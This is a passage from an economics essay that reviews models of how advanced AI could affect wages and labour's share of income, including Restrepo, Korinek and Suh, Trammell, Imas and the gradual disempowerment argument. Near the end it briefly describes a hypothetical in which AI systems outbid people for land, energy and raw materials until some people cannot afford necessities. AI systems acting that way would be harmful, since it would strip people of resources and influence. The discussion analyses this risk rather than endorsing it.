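| 0 | $2.25 million | $22,500 | 100% |
| 100 | $4.5 million | $22,500 | 50% |
| 200 | $6 million | $40,000 | 67% |
| 2,000 | $24 million | $40,000 | 17% |
| 20,000 | $204 million | $40,000 | 2% |

The first 100 units of compute all go into cooking, and the cooks become nurses. Over the next 100 units, meals become plentiful and nurses scarce, so both the wage and labour's share rise, as cost disease predicts. At 200 units a nurse earns $40,000, the same as the cost of four units of compute. From then on, firms put compute into nursing too, and each further unit adds $10,000 to output without raising anyone's wage.

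If no machine could ever do nursing, the wage would instead rise toward $90,000 and labour's share toward 100 percent, but output would never pass $9 million. Workers would earn more than twice as much as they would if machines could do it, but the economy would be far smaller.

### The ceiling on labour's share

Proposition 5 follows from the same formula. Add up the compute that it would take to replace every person, and call the sum human compute. Labour's share of income can't be higher than

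human compute / (total compute + human compute)

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the lower figure, eight billion people together perform 8 × 10^25. The ceiling on the labour share is then about 44 percent when total compute, excluding human brains, is 10^26 operations a second, and 0.8 percent when it is 10^28.

| Total compute (operations a second) | Ceiling at 10^16 per person | Ceiling at 10^18 per person |
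|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10^26 | 44% | 99% |
| 10^28 | 0.8% | 44% |
| 10^30 | 0.008% | 0.8% |

The first row is Restrepo's figure for the world's present capacity, but it comes from an estimate for early 2023, and companies have built many data centres since. Capacity was about 10^18 in 2007, so it grew roughly a thousandfold in 16 years. At that pace it would reach 10^26 around 2050 and 10^28 around 2060. These dates are very rough because the 2007 and 2023 estimates count different kinds of computers and because investment has sped up.

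The ceiling also depends on software, which affects how much compute a machine needs for a person's hardest task. That amount need not match what the brain uses. If software did the work with a hundredth of the operations, the ceiling at 10^26 would be 0.8 percent instead of 44 percent. If machines needed a hundred times as many operations as the brain, labour could keep most of income until compute reached 10^28. The calculation also counts every child and retired person among the eight billion, so the true ceiling is lower than the table shows.

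Because the contributions of people and compute to output add together, labour's share is also the fraction of output that would disappear if everyone stopped working. The paper's title refers to this. In the cooking and nursing economy with 20,000 units of compute, a general strike would reduce output from $204 million to $200 million. Restrepo contrasts this with today's economy, which would collapse if half of all people stopped working.

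### Better off than before machines, worse off than the year before

Under Proposition 6, total wages are never lower than they were before AGI. The argument is that some workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce exactly what they used to. If doing so raised total output, the economy would not have been organised efficiently, which contradicts the assumption of competitive markets. Workers must therefore earn at least as much outside the zone as they could inside it. In the example, workers earn $40,000 in the AI economy and would earn $22,500 in the zone.

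The comparison is with an economy that has no compute, but a worker's actual alternative is the wage she earned last year. Two further propositions cover the transition. If compute limits automation (Proposition 7), firms adopt AI for a task gradually, as enough compute becomes available. Total wages rise throughout, but each group of workers has periods of falling pay while AI takes over one of its tasks. The table above shows such a transition.

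If software is the limit instead (Proposition 8), compute is already plentiful when a task becomes automatable, so firms switch at once. Suppose the cooking and nursing economy has 20,000 units of compute before any machine can nurse. Each nurse then earns about $89,000, because meals are almost free and only nursing is in short supply. The day nursing software works, the wage falls to $40,000 and total output rises about 23-fold, with nearly all of it going to the owners of compute.

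Proposition 8 shows that every group of workers suffers such a drop when software automates the last of its tasks. The group had been earning a premium because of cost disease, and a higher premium means a larger drop. Restrepo expects the real transition to combine both patterns.

Proposition 6 also covers only total wages. Someone whose best skill takes little compute to replace can earn less than they did before AI even while the total rises.

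### When AI does the research too

Propositions 9 to 11 let compute do scientific work as well as production. Output then carries an extra factor, Z, for the level of technology:

Y = Z · A · (compute used in production + human compute)

In the long run, technology (Z) grows at g/β, where g is the growth rate of compute and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The value of ϕ that Jones and Tonetti use corresponds to a β of 3. If compute grows by 30 percent a year, technology then grows by 10 percent and output by 40 percent. Growth is fast but doesn't explode, because that would require an explosion of compute. With a β of 3, the best policy devotes at most a quarter of compute to science in the long run, but a larger share at first if scientific knowledge lags behind the available computing power.

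Restrepo doesn't dwell on what this does to wages, but the wage is now Z · A · c, so it rises with technology, by 10 percent a year in this example. His conclusion that pay does not rise in an AGI economy holds only if nothing but compute improves. Labour's share goes to zero either way, because Z raises the output of people and machines equally.

### How well the premises hold up

The paper's discussants, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), accept the logic but question nearly every assumption behind it. They doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete, because people watch sport to see human effort. Goods of this kind, which Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* calls "human-intrinsic", violate the first premise. Labour's share still vanishes, though, if AGI can do enough work for output to grow without limit and the price of the remaining human work stays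 bounded. The result therefore depends on how high people would bid up the price of a human performance.

A harder problem is that Restrepo's formula includes only people and compute. Some materials, such as rare earth minerals, can't be made from either. When they run short, each extra unit of compute adds less to output than the one before, so A falls, and wages fall with it because they equal A times a fixed number. The zone without AI no longer guarantees the old wage either, since it would have to compete with the AI economy for land and minerals. Restrepo acknowledges this, but argues that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that the sum of wages and the returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise. That sum can rise while wages fall, however, which could leave people who own no land worse off. In a survey of the subject, Trammell and Korinek find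 that full automation may push wages up or down, depending partly on the importance of natural resources.

The discussants also point out that his formula treats consumption like production, as if doubling everything doubled people's welfare. It therefore leaves out the shift toward services as people get richer, and goods that are valuable only because others don't have them. Including these would change how fast measured output grows, but it would not lift the cap on pay for any work that compute can do, because nobody has a reason to pay more for a worker than for an equally good machine.

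Their doubts about rising compute bear directly on the ceiling. If total compute stalled at 10^24 operations a second, the ceiling at 10^16 per person would stay at 99 percent and labour's share would be safe. Thompson and colleagues offer these reasons to expect a slowdown:

- Microprocessors improved by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003, but by only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018. Chips that do many calculations in parallel, as AI chips do, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits.
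- Most of the improvement in language models from 2014 to 2023 came from spending more on compute. Better algorithms contributed the equivalent of a 22,000-fold increase in compute and more efficient hardware a 45-fold increase.
- A study of computer vision found that employing people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year.

The slowdown in ordinary processors mattered less than it might have because companies bought so many more chips. Whether they keep buying more depends on whether compute pays for itself. Restrepo's model doesn't show whether it will, because he takes the growth of compute as given.

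### A race between automation and capital

An earlier model does include the decision to build more machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by the compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do more demanding tasks every year, in line with trends such as Moore's law, so they take over more of the list. On the tasks machines can do, one unit of capital does the same work as one worker.

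The model has two regimes. If f is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, workers earn more than machines as long as

K/L > f / (1 − f)

where K/L is capital per worker. Otherwise people have too few tasks of their own, some of them end up doing the same work as machines, and everyone earns what a machine earns. This happens however strongly the tasks complement one another. Korinek and Suh illustrate the switch with ten units of capital per worker and a σ of 0.2. Their formulas give these values, with the wage before automation set to 1:

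| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Over most of the table, automation raises wages and barely reduces labour's share of income. Then the wage falls by about 85 percent as machines take over another tenth of the tasks. Someone who had seen only the earlier gains would have good reason to expect weak links to keep protecting workers' pay.

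The last row also shows that the two papers are consistent. Korinek and Suh describe a wage collapse and Restrepo proves that workers gain, but they compare the same final wage with different starting points. In the table, the final wage equals the wage before the first machine was introduced, which is the lowest that Proposition 6 allows.

More capital can postpone the fall in wages. Workers keep their premium at 90 percent automation if there are more than 9 units of capital per worker, at 99 percent if there are more than 99, and at 99.9 percent if there are more than 999. So if firms automate a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year, capital per worker must grow at roughly the same pace to preserve the premium. That is easy at the historical rate of 1.7 percent. If firms automated a fifth of the remaining tasks every year, the speed needed for Bayesian Investor's forecast, capital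 per worker would have to grow by about 25 percent a year. Once machines can do every task, the wage falls however much capital people accumulate.

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures that differ in how many very hard tasks there are. If there is always a long tail of harder tasks, wages rise forever at about the pace of the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, growth is about ten times faster but wages collapse. In the fourth future, AI quickly automates a large block of work, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages also collapse in this case, but they recover once capital has caught up. This resembles a world in which AI can do office work long before robots can do physical work in buildings, and workers would have to get through years of low wages before the recovery.

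Their model also gives a condition for capital to keep growing, which answers part of the discussants' worry about compute. After full automation, consumption and eventually capital grow at

(A − ρ − δ) / η

where A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, δ is the fraction of it that wears out, ρ is how impatient people are to consume, and η measures how reluctant they are to let consumption change over time. Suppose that $1 million of computers produces $300,000 of output a year and loses a fifth of its value, that ρ is 2 percent and that η is 1. Capital then grows by 8 percent a year without end. If the same computers produced only $200,000, nobody would want to build up more of them, and labour's share would stop falling. Scarce minerals would eventually push A below the threshold. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource to the model, the economy stagnates and wages collapse as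 well.

### Where today's economies stand

Whether more automation raises average pay depends on whether labour's share of income is above or below the level that maximises wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that it is still above that level in the United States and eleven other rich countries, so more automation should raise average pay in all twelve. America's labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. They estimate that the decline since 1954 accounts for about 16 percent of the growth in real wages up to 2019.

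The direction of this result is plausible and fits the upper rows of the table, but the number is much less certain. The formula compares dollars of capital with hours of work, and counting the capital in cents would change the answer, so there is no natural scale on which an economy is "above" the best share. The formula also assumes competitive markets. If labour's share fell because large firms gained market power, as some economists believe, the fall lowered wages instead of raising them. An estimate from the past can't show how close the peak is, since wages in Korinek and Suh's example look healthiest just before they drop.

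These papers discuss two remedies: slowing automation and giving workers a share of the capital. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers significant gains in a world heading for full automation, but would sacrifice a growing fraction of output. To share the capital, Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and distributing the income from it. Autor and Kausik point to Norway, which invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Many other countries rich in minerals have low labour shares and poor records on democracy.

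Ownership of compute would not need to be equal to protect people's incomes. In the cooking and nursing economy, each worker loses about $49,000 a year when nursing software arrives. Owning five of the 20,000 units of compute would make up for that loss, while an equal division would give each worker 200. Before the software arrives, a unit earns only about $2 a year because it can only add to a glut of meals. Afterwards, it earns $10,000 a year. Workers who had bought a few units early would end up better off, but those who tried to buy them afterwards would face a much higher price with less than half their old wage.

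## Whether people keep paying for work because a person did it

Labour's share of income vanishes in Restrepo's model partly because he assumes that enough compute can match the human touch in any work. This assumption fails for human-intrinsic goods, which buyers want a person to have made or performed. Better machines can't replace the people who provide these goods, so labour's share depends on how much of their income buyers would spend on such goods.

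### How a mild preference can take over spending

Philip Trammell, Korinek's co-author on the survey of automation, begins his essay for Forethought, a research organisation, with a case that favours workers. He imagines someone who consumes K units of machine-made goods and L units of human work. Her satisfaction, which economists call utility, is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this example, a consumer can get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 more from human work. She could live well without human work, and even the first bit of it is worth only a tenth as much to her as the first bit of machine-made goods.

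Competitive prices are proportional to what one more unit is worth to buyers, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. Multiplying each by its quantity gives spending, so labour's share is

L · e^(−L) / (L · e^(−L) + 10K · e^(−K))

There is never more than one worker per person, so keep L at 1 and let K grow:

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Price of human work, in machine-made goods | Labour's share of spending |
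|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 12% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

By the last row she has so many machine-made goods that another unit is worth almost nothing to her, and human work is the only thing left that she would pay much for, even though her liking for it has not grown. In the spending formula, σ in effect falls from 1 in the first row to 0.1 in the last. Labour's share falls from 29 percent when K is 0.1 to a low of 9 percent when K is 1, and then rises, so early data from this economy would suggest that workers were steadily losing out.

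Trammell says standard models leave this out because of two habits among economists. Most of these models have a single good, called output, which people either consume or turn into machines, so making another machine always means giving up the same amount of consumption. In these models, labour keeps a high share of income only if people remain essential for building machines as well as for putting on concerts. That is much harder to believe, since hardly anyone cares whether a person assembled the robot that built their car. And if machines did need people to build them, they would never become plentiful enough to reach the bottom of the table.

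He therefore uses separate formulas for machines and consumption, in which robots build robots and human work matters only to consumers. Suppose a robot can build half a robot a year, a tenth of all robots wear out each year, and 60 percent of robots build other robots while the rest serve consumers. The stock of robots then grows by 20 percent a year, and K rises from 2 to 10 in about nine years. Even if income includes the value of the new robots, labour's share rises from 5 to 97 percent, while machine output keeps growing at 20 percent a year. GDP growth would end up at about 0.6 percent a year, because the growing part of the economy would by then be 3 percent of it.

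The robot owners would have to value building robots for its own sake, though, because they are as sated with machine-made goods as everyone else. If people saved only to consume more later, and discounted the future by 2 percent a year, K would rise by about 0.3 units a year and take 25 years to go from 2 to 10. Labour's share would end up just as high, after a much milder boom.

The other habit is to assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same way, so that nothing is a luxury. In Trammell's example, human work is a luxury. At the prices in the row where K is 5, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys no human work, the average person spends 52 percent of their budget on it, and the share rises toward about five-sixths for the very rich. If everyone grew richer, the economy would shift toward human work even if relative prices stayed the same.

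### What richer people buy

A formula can't establish that real people value work because a person did it, but the economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that they do. He expects spending and jobs to move from goods that machines make cheaply to what he calls the relational sector, where the person is part of what the customer buys. This sector includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, personal chefs and tailors. He claims only that labour's share of national income will stay substantial in rich countries, not that it will rise or hold steady.

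He opens with the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to improve its margins, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and the return of good seats had got customers to stay longer. This is one company's account of itself, and it credits seating, which is not labour, along with the baristas' work.

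Research on whole economies supports Imas more strongly. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) estimated that rising incomes account for more than 75 percent of the historical movement from farming to manufacturing to services, and changes in relative prices for about a quarter. Cost disease would then be the smaller force, and AI would shift people's spending further toward services by making them richer, even if it automated every sector at the same speed. In 2022, the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

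These figures show that richer people buy more services, but not that they want a person to provide them. Hardly any machine could teach a class or wait on tables in 2022, so the data would look the same whether diners valued having a human waiter or only wanted the food. Imas's count of nearly 50 million Americans in relational sectors has the same limitation.

His experiments address the question more directly. Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that people offered roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that the experimenters would exclude some others, chosen at random, from getting it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. He and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid on art prints. A human-made print gained 44 percent in value when it was the only copy instead of one of many, but an AI-generated print gained only 21 percent. People seem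 to regard anything AI makes as reproducible, even if the seller promises not to make more copies.

Imas expects people to spend more and more on things others can't have as incomes rise, because the desire for exclusivity is hard to satisfy fully. But human labour is only one source of exclusivity. Being unique still raised the value of the AI print by 21 percent, and a house on a private beach is exclusive because of its location.

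### Work that machines might never learn

Michael Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, argues that some human work will last whether or not buyers care who does it, because some skills come only from first-hand experience. One example is noticing from a patient's posture that something is wrong before she says so. The data that AI systems learn from record what people wrote and did, but not what it was like to be there. Wong therefore sets AI's level of this skill at exactly zero, however much compute it has.

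Telling a patient that she has cancer takes medical knowledge and the ability to read her reactions, and each is of little use without the other. When skills are complements like this, an AI that entirely lacks one produces nothing, so such tasks stay with people permanently. As compute gets cheaper, AI takes over all other tasks and the share of spending on human tasks approaches 100 percent, much as in Baumol's model. In Wong's main simulation, half of all tasks are permanently human and the real wage for first-hand skill rises about 4.5-fold. It rises 2.6-fold if 65 percent of tasks are permanently human, and 15-fold if only 25 percent are, because the same workers' skill is then scarcer relative to everything else.

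The result depends on that zero. Wong assigns each contested task to people or AI, whichever produces more per dollar, and the price of compute falls toward nothing. If AI had even a hundredth of a nurse's skill at reading patients, its output per dollar would eventually exceed hers, and no task would stay human. That rule favors AI too much, since a hundred clumsy conversations don't add up to one good one. Still, the wage forecast deserves little trust, because it collapses if that zero becomes a small positive number.

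The zero is also hard to defend factually. Wong's leading example is IKEA, which retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design consultants after a chatbot began handling about 47 percent of customers' questions. The new work brought in about €1.3 billion. But the consultants work remotely, so their conversations are easy to record, and recordings matched to what each customer bought would be useful training data.

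### What buyers pay when they know who made it

If AI could do these jobs as well as people, the case for lasting human work would depend on buyers who care who did the work. In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes listeners who enjoyed, and even preferred, AI-generated songs until they learned that AI had made the songs.

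*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports experiments in which people judged visual art labeled human-made to be more valuable than art labeled AI-made. According to a summary from Columbia Business School, they did not value the same piece more highly when AI was not mentioned. The premium seems to come from the contrast with AI, so it could grow as AI-made goods spread and buyers constantly see the contrast, or fade once buyers are so used to AI that they stop thinking about it.

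People's stated opinions can differ greatly from what they pay. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half of them learned that ChatGPT had written it, and the other half believed Brown had. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it, knowing that the researchers might hold them to their answers.

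Readers who knew that AI wrote the story rated it clearly lower, especially for authenticity. But they offered practically the same amount of money, with a gap of 0.2 cents on an average of about 18 cents, and the same amount of work. Afterwards, 36.6 percent of participants said they would pay more for human writing. In this group, the AI label lowered ratings even further but still made no detectable difference to what they offered.

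*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three studies of a small market for computer games, with 1,025 participants in total. Some people designed games by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, and others made offers to play those games for at least a minute instead of a plain black-and-white version. The AI also designed games alone, from one general prompt and with no chance to test the result. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Games by professionals, including graphic designers and game developers, also drew lower offers than the AI's. Amateur designers had expected to beat the AI by 9 cents, and professionals by 17 cents.

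Some buyers also saw a label saying whether a person or an AI had designed the game. The AI's lead was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their payment didn't help the human designs either. These results count against a large premium for human design but don't rule out a modest one. Judging by the p-value Conlon and Schwardmann report, the label could have moved the gap by six or seven cents in people's favour, about a sixth of the price of a human-designed game, without the study detecting it.

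An AI also wrote the code for every game in this market, so buyers were choosing between more and less human involvement in a machine-made product. Both experiments tested products that people enjoy alone (a minute with a computer game and the end of a short story), but in most of Imas's relational sector the customer meets the worker. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt how far their results extend to superstar markets such as music and books.

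For now these experiments are better evidence than the surveys about creative work that many people do for a living, such as illustration or copywriting. A label that says "made by a person" seems to be worth little in that work. Although hardly anyone makes a living from chess, it is the best evidence that people will keep paying for human work, because it is a real market in which machines have long been better and people still spend more to watch humans.

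### What else could take the money

Trammell doubts that his own formula describes the future. In the formula, human work comes to dominate spending because everything else becomes plentiful, but many other things will stay scarce. These include natural resources, unspoiled beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, patented goods, and inventions that nobody can yet mass-produce. Mining now makes up 1.2 percent of American GDP, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation combined, and wages in those three sectors are less than 0.6 percent of GDP.

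This objection lowers the upper limit on labour's share of income, but not to zero. If spending ends up divided among several scarce things, human work can be one of them. Imas accepts this, and expects a good deal of income to go to land, energy and compute.

Contests are a greater threat to labour's share, because people can keep spending on them without ever having enough. An army's value depends on how it compares with the other side's. Suppose only a country's share of all weapons matters. When everyone's arsenal doubles, each weapon loses about half its value, so total military spending is worth as much as before, however many weapons robots make. If that spending matched what people spend on human work, labour's share would settle at a half instead of approaching 100 percent. Trammell adds that if the side with the larger force almost always wins, an extra weapon may not lose any value,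 and the military share of the economy can rise indefinitely.

Spending on a contest can also stop growing. Once both sides in a lawsuit have enough lawyers, the verdict probably depends on the evidence, and further spending on lawyers is wasted. Rivals can agree to stop competing, too, as states have done with some weapons. Advertising and hacking seem harder to limit by agreement.

Generosity could drive labour's share of income toward zero, as an arms race could. Trammell imagines an owner of capital who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible. She would value the millionth unit of capital as much as the first, and in principle one such person could accumulate enough to have this effect.

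Human work also costs the buyer time. To show what this does, Trammell changes the formula to

u = (1 − L) · N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

where L is now the fraction of her time that a person spends on human-intrinsic goods and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. An hour with a human performer is worth 1, and it costs her an hour of machine entertainment worth N(1 − e^(−K)). With K at 2 and N at 1, the machine's hour is worth 0.86 and she spends all her time with people. If N rises to 1.5, the machine's hour is worth 1.3, and she wouldn't go to a concert if it were free. Trammell compares this with riders who prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber. They would not switch back for a free ride, any more than most people would return to horses. Human-made goods that take no time can still take up space or appetite, as a handmade sofa does in a living room.

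The all-or-nothing answer comes from assuming that the thousandth hour of human or machine entertainment is as good as the first. People tire of things, so most would probably mix the two. Even a small share of their time could take up a large share of their spending. Someone who spends nine hours in ten on machine entertainment that costs almost nothing, and the tenth with a human musician, may be spending nearly her whole entertainment budget on the musician. The argument about time is decisive only if machines become so much better that people don't want even that tenth hour.

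### New products, Coca-Cola and Mongolia

The objection that does most to undermine the table is that people keep inventing things to buy. Trammell replaces the fixed 10 in his formula with a ceiling N, which new products raise:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Start with spending split evenly, with K, L and N all at 1. What happens to labour's share as machine output grows depends on how fast N rises with it:

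| Machine-made goods per person (K) | No new products (N stays at 1) | N grows as the square root of K | N grows as fast as K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 46% | 9% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 1% |

Slow invention only delays the rise in labour's share. To hold that share at about 27 percent while K goes from a thousand to a million, invention would have to raise N roughly 500-fold, nearly as much as output grows. Trammell thinks something like this is likely, because AI will do the inventing and the range of possible products is close to endless. His forecast therefore requires very fast invention, and his support for that comes mostly from history.

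Hubmer (2023), whom both Trammell and Imas cite, studied recent changes in the US labour share with data on 362 kinds of goods. Capital goods had become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and richer households spent a larger fraction of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. According to Trammell's table, both should have helped workers, but the labour share fell because new technology let capital do more and more of the work in producing each kind of good.

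Trammell takes this as a sign that technology can outweigh preferences. Imas draws the milder conclusion that demand can lean toward labour while labour's overall share declines. Hubmer's data fit both readings, but they measure how much labour goes into a product, not whether buyers care that a person did the work. A restaurant that installs a dishwashing machine uses less labour, and its diners don't mind. The finding is therefore strong evidence that rising incomes alone don't protect the labour share, but much weaker evidence about a future in which the only human work left is work that buyers insist a person do.

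Trammell relies on two analogies for that future, one of them from the soda market. Coca-Cola Original made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today, because new sodas kept appearing and each attracted some of Coke's customers. If 7Up had been the only other soda, a large enough increase in its supply would eventually have raised Coke's share, as in the first table. The scarcer and more expensive a product becomes, the more anyone can earn by inventing an alternative to it.

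One reply to the comparison with Coke is that human work is a whole category, which grows when people invent new things to do for one another, such as podcasts and personal training. Coca-Cola Original is a single recipe, so even sales of Diet Coke count against it, although the same company makes both. Another reply is that a rival can come close to Coke's taste, but no robot can come closer to being a person. Trammell anticipates this second reply, noting that nobody can copy the origin of Champagne or Trappist ale either, yet new drinks have taken market share from them. He grants that football and chess may be different, since even enormous spending on artificial players might never produce a substitute for Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen.

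The second analogy is set in Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there could have reasoned that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, while a song would always need a singer. The share of spending that went to songs would then approach 100 percent. After a thousand years of growth, that share is still close to zero, because people bought cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

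Songs are a narrow test of whether people pay for work because a person did it. If the Mongolian economist had predicted that a growing share of workers would teach, nurse and cook for other people, she would have been right. But those workers kept their jobs because no machine could do them, so their jobs don't show that people value human work for its own sake. Recordings also let people hear human voices all day while spending very little on singers.

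Imas gives a different reply, about artisans in general. Factory-made shirts and chairs replaced handmade ones when most households were too poor to care who had made them. He expects spending to shift back toward human work once cheap goods take up only a small part of the budget, and he notes that billionaires buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. In a comment on the essay, Trammell answered that the rich have probably preferred artisans' work since the Dark Ages, and that people are now hundreds of times richer but still spend almost nothing on human performers. Today's billionaires choose among today's products, so their spending is no better a guide to ordinary budgets in a future economy than a medieval lord's spending is to the budget of an American who earns $40,000.

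Trammell makes the stronger case about performers and artisans. Past behavior can't settle the question for teachers, nurses and carers, because nobody has yet had the choice of an equally good machine. The analogies also fit a small but lasting share for human work better than one that disappears. Coke has lost ground for most of a century and still sells, as does champagne.

### Status, and who would earn the money

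Rich people may also want human work simply because others can't have it, and Imas expects demand to last for this reason. Trammell thinks that in the long run competition for status will favour capital over labour. People can show off by hiring an entourage, but also by owning a sports team, a newspaper or a rocket company, or by climbing a ranking of the wealthiest. Those who compete through investment get richer while those who hire entourages spend their money, so wealth gradually collects in the hands of the investors. In principle, two people competing over who owns more machines could drive capital's share of income close to 100 percent.

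The process is slow and easy to interrupt. Fortunes pass to heirs who may prefer the entourage, and governments can tax those fortunes. It also requires robots that build robots without human help, because otherwise competing to own more machines would create jobs.

Even if spending on human work stays high, the money may go to few people. Trammell notes that labour's share could stay well above zero only because of a handful of top entertainers, while everyone else's wages shrink as a fraction of GDP. How widely the money is spread depends largely on which kinds of human work people want. Heavy spending on care would support many carers, because each can look after only a few patients. Heavy spending on football could go to a few players, since the whole world can watch the same match.

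## What the gradual disempowerment argument assumes about human work

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with people's power over governments, firms and culture, which they think people have largely because these institutions can't function without them. Labour's share of income could stay high without preserving this power. If a handful of star entertainers earned most of a rich society's wages, for example, they could not bring down a government by refusing to perform.

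### How the argument runs

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee as an example. Farmers, shippers, scientists and baristas supply it because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because they do useful work themselves. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP. People sometimes steer this system on purpose, by striking, boycotting or refusing to work for a firm they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues think the unplanned steering matters more, because millions of ordinary purchases and decisions about work push firms toward what people want.

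Earlier machines took over some tasks but left others for workers to move to. The calculator took over arithmetic, but someone still had to know which numbers to multiply and why. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to learn that part too, so workers who lose one task will find AI already doing the next. Income would then no longer go mainly to workers, and households could buy less unless governments redistributed on an unprecedented scale.

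Firms would have reasons to replace workers quickly, because employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, few of which apply to AI systems. Firms and students would also stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to acquire. That could slow the economy in a weak-links world, because once the other tasks are free, output is proportional to the remaining human work. If too few people train as nurses because they expect robots to take over, nursing becomes scarcer and more expensive, which increases the incentive to build the robots.

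The argument about states has the same form. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and police officers can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that traces public schooling and wider political rights partly to these needs. They compare a future state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which are funded by oil revenue and whose governments have less reason to respond to citizens.

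Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" to mean that people stay rich but lose their influence. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

### Is cost disease missing?

The gradual disempowerment paper does not use the terms "Baumol", "cost disease", "bottleneck" or "comparative advantage". It uses "complement" once, as a verb, in a passage about culture. It mentions the labour share as a historical fact, as a cause of weaker household spending, as something that "gradually tends toward zero" and as one of several statistics to monitor. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented the argument in *Position* at a machine-learning conference in July 2025, and the abstract also leaves out cost disease.

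The effect still appears in the paper's only graph of wages. Kulveit and colleagues based the graph on simulations by Korinek and Suh, whose model treats tasks as complements. Wages rise at first, because early automation makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

The graph assumes that the fraction of tasks left to people falls to zero within a fixed time. Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share* that this is only one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, and that wages keep rising in the one where harder tasks never run out. Nottingham hoped at first that people could stay ahead by using AI to become more capable and take on harder work. Philip Trammell replied that high wages give firms a reason to automate whatever work people move into, which Nottingham found sobering. Restrepo reaches a similar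 conclusion about essential work, assuming that enough compute can do any of it.

The criticism that the gradual disempowerment argument leaves out cost disease is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the effect could raise wages for a while, but they never discuss the possibility that it lasts. In arguing for full automation, they describe AI as a superior substitute for human cognition and give little reason to expect that machines will soon rewire old buildings or calm confused patients. If people keep doing such work for decades, it may be essential enough to preserve their influence.

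Kulveit's later post, *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, mentions Baumol once, in a list of standard effects that economists are used to explaining to the public. He objects instead to assumptions he thinks economists' models quietly make: that AI systems own nothing, want nothing and leave governments unchanged. Property, for example, is often a database entry that a state chooses to enforce. He suggests that if a model depends on ten such assumptions and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the model holds in 0.6 percent of possible worlds. But the same arithmetic would lower the probability of his own scenario, which also needs many things to go a particular way.

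The post also explains why comparative advantage may not protect wages. A human expert has to give up one job to do another, but an AI system can be copied to do both. If AI could do all work as cheaply as it now does routine copywriting, Kulveit thinks the price of human labour could fall to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. Employers might not hire anyone even at that price, because people would be too slow or unable to follow communication between machines. Restrepo's workers do far better because he assumes that replacing a person takes a lot of compute and that people can still produce things the old way.

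A commenter on *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* wrote that AI consumers and changeable human preferences don't seem to undercut models in which the labour share shrinks. This is a good point, and those models support Kulveit's premise anyway. Kulveit answered that he objects to papers such as Daron Acemoglu's on the near-term effects of AI and to an essay by Trammell on capital, and named Korinek as the main example of an economist who avoids the mistake he criticises. Organisers of workshops on the world after AGI have since published a lecture by Korinek, *The economics of transformative AI*, so the people worried about disempowerment do listen to economists.

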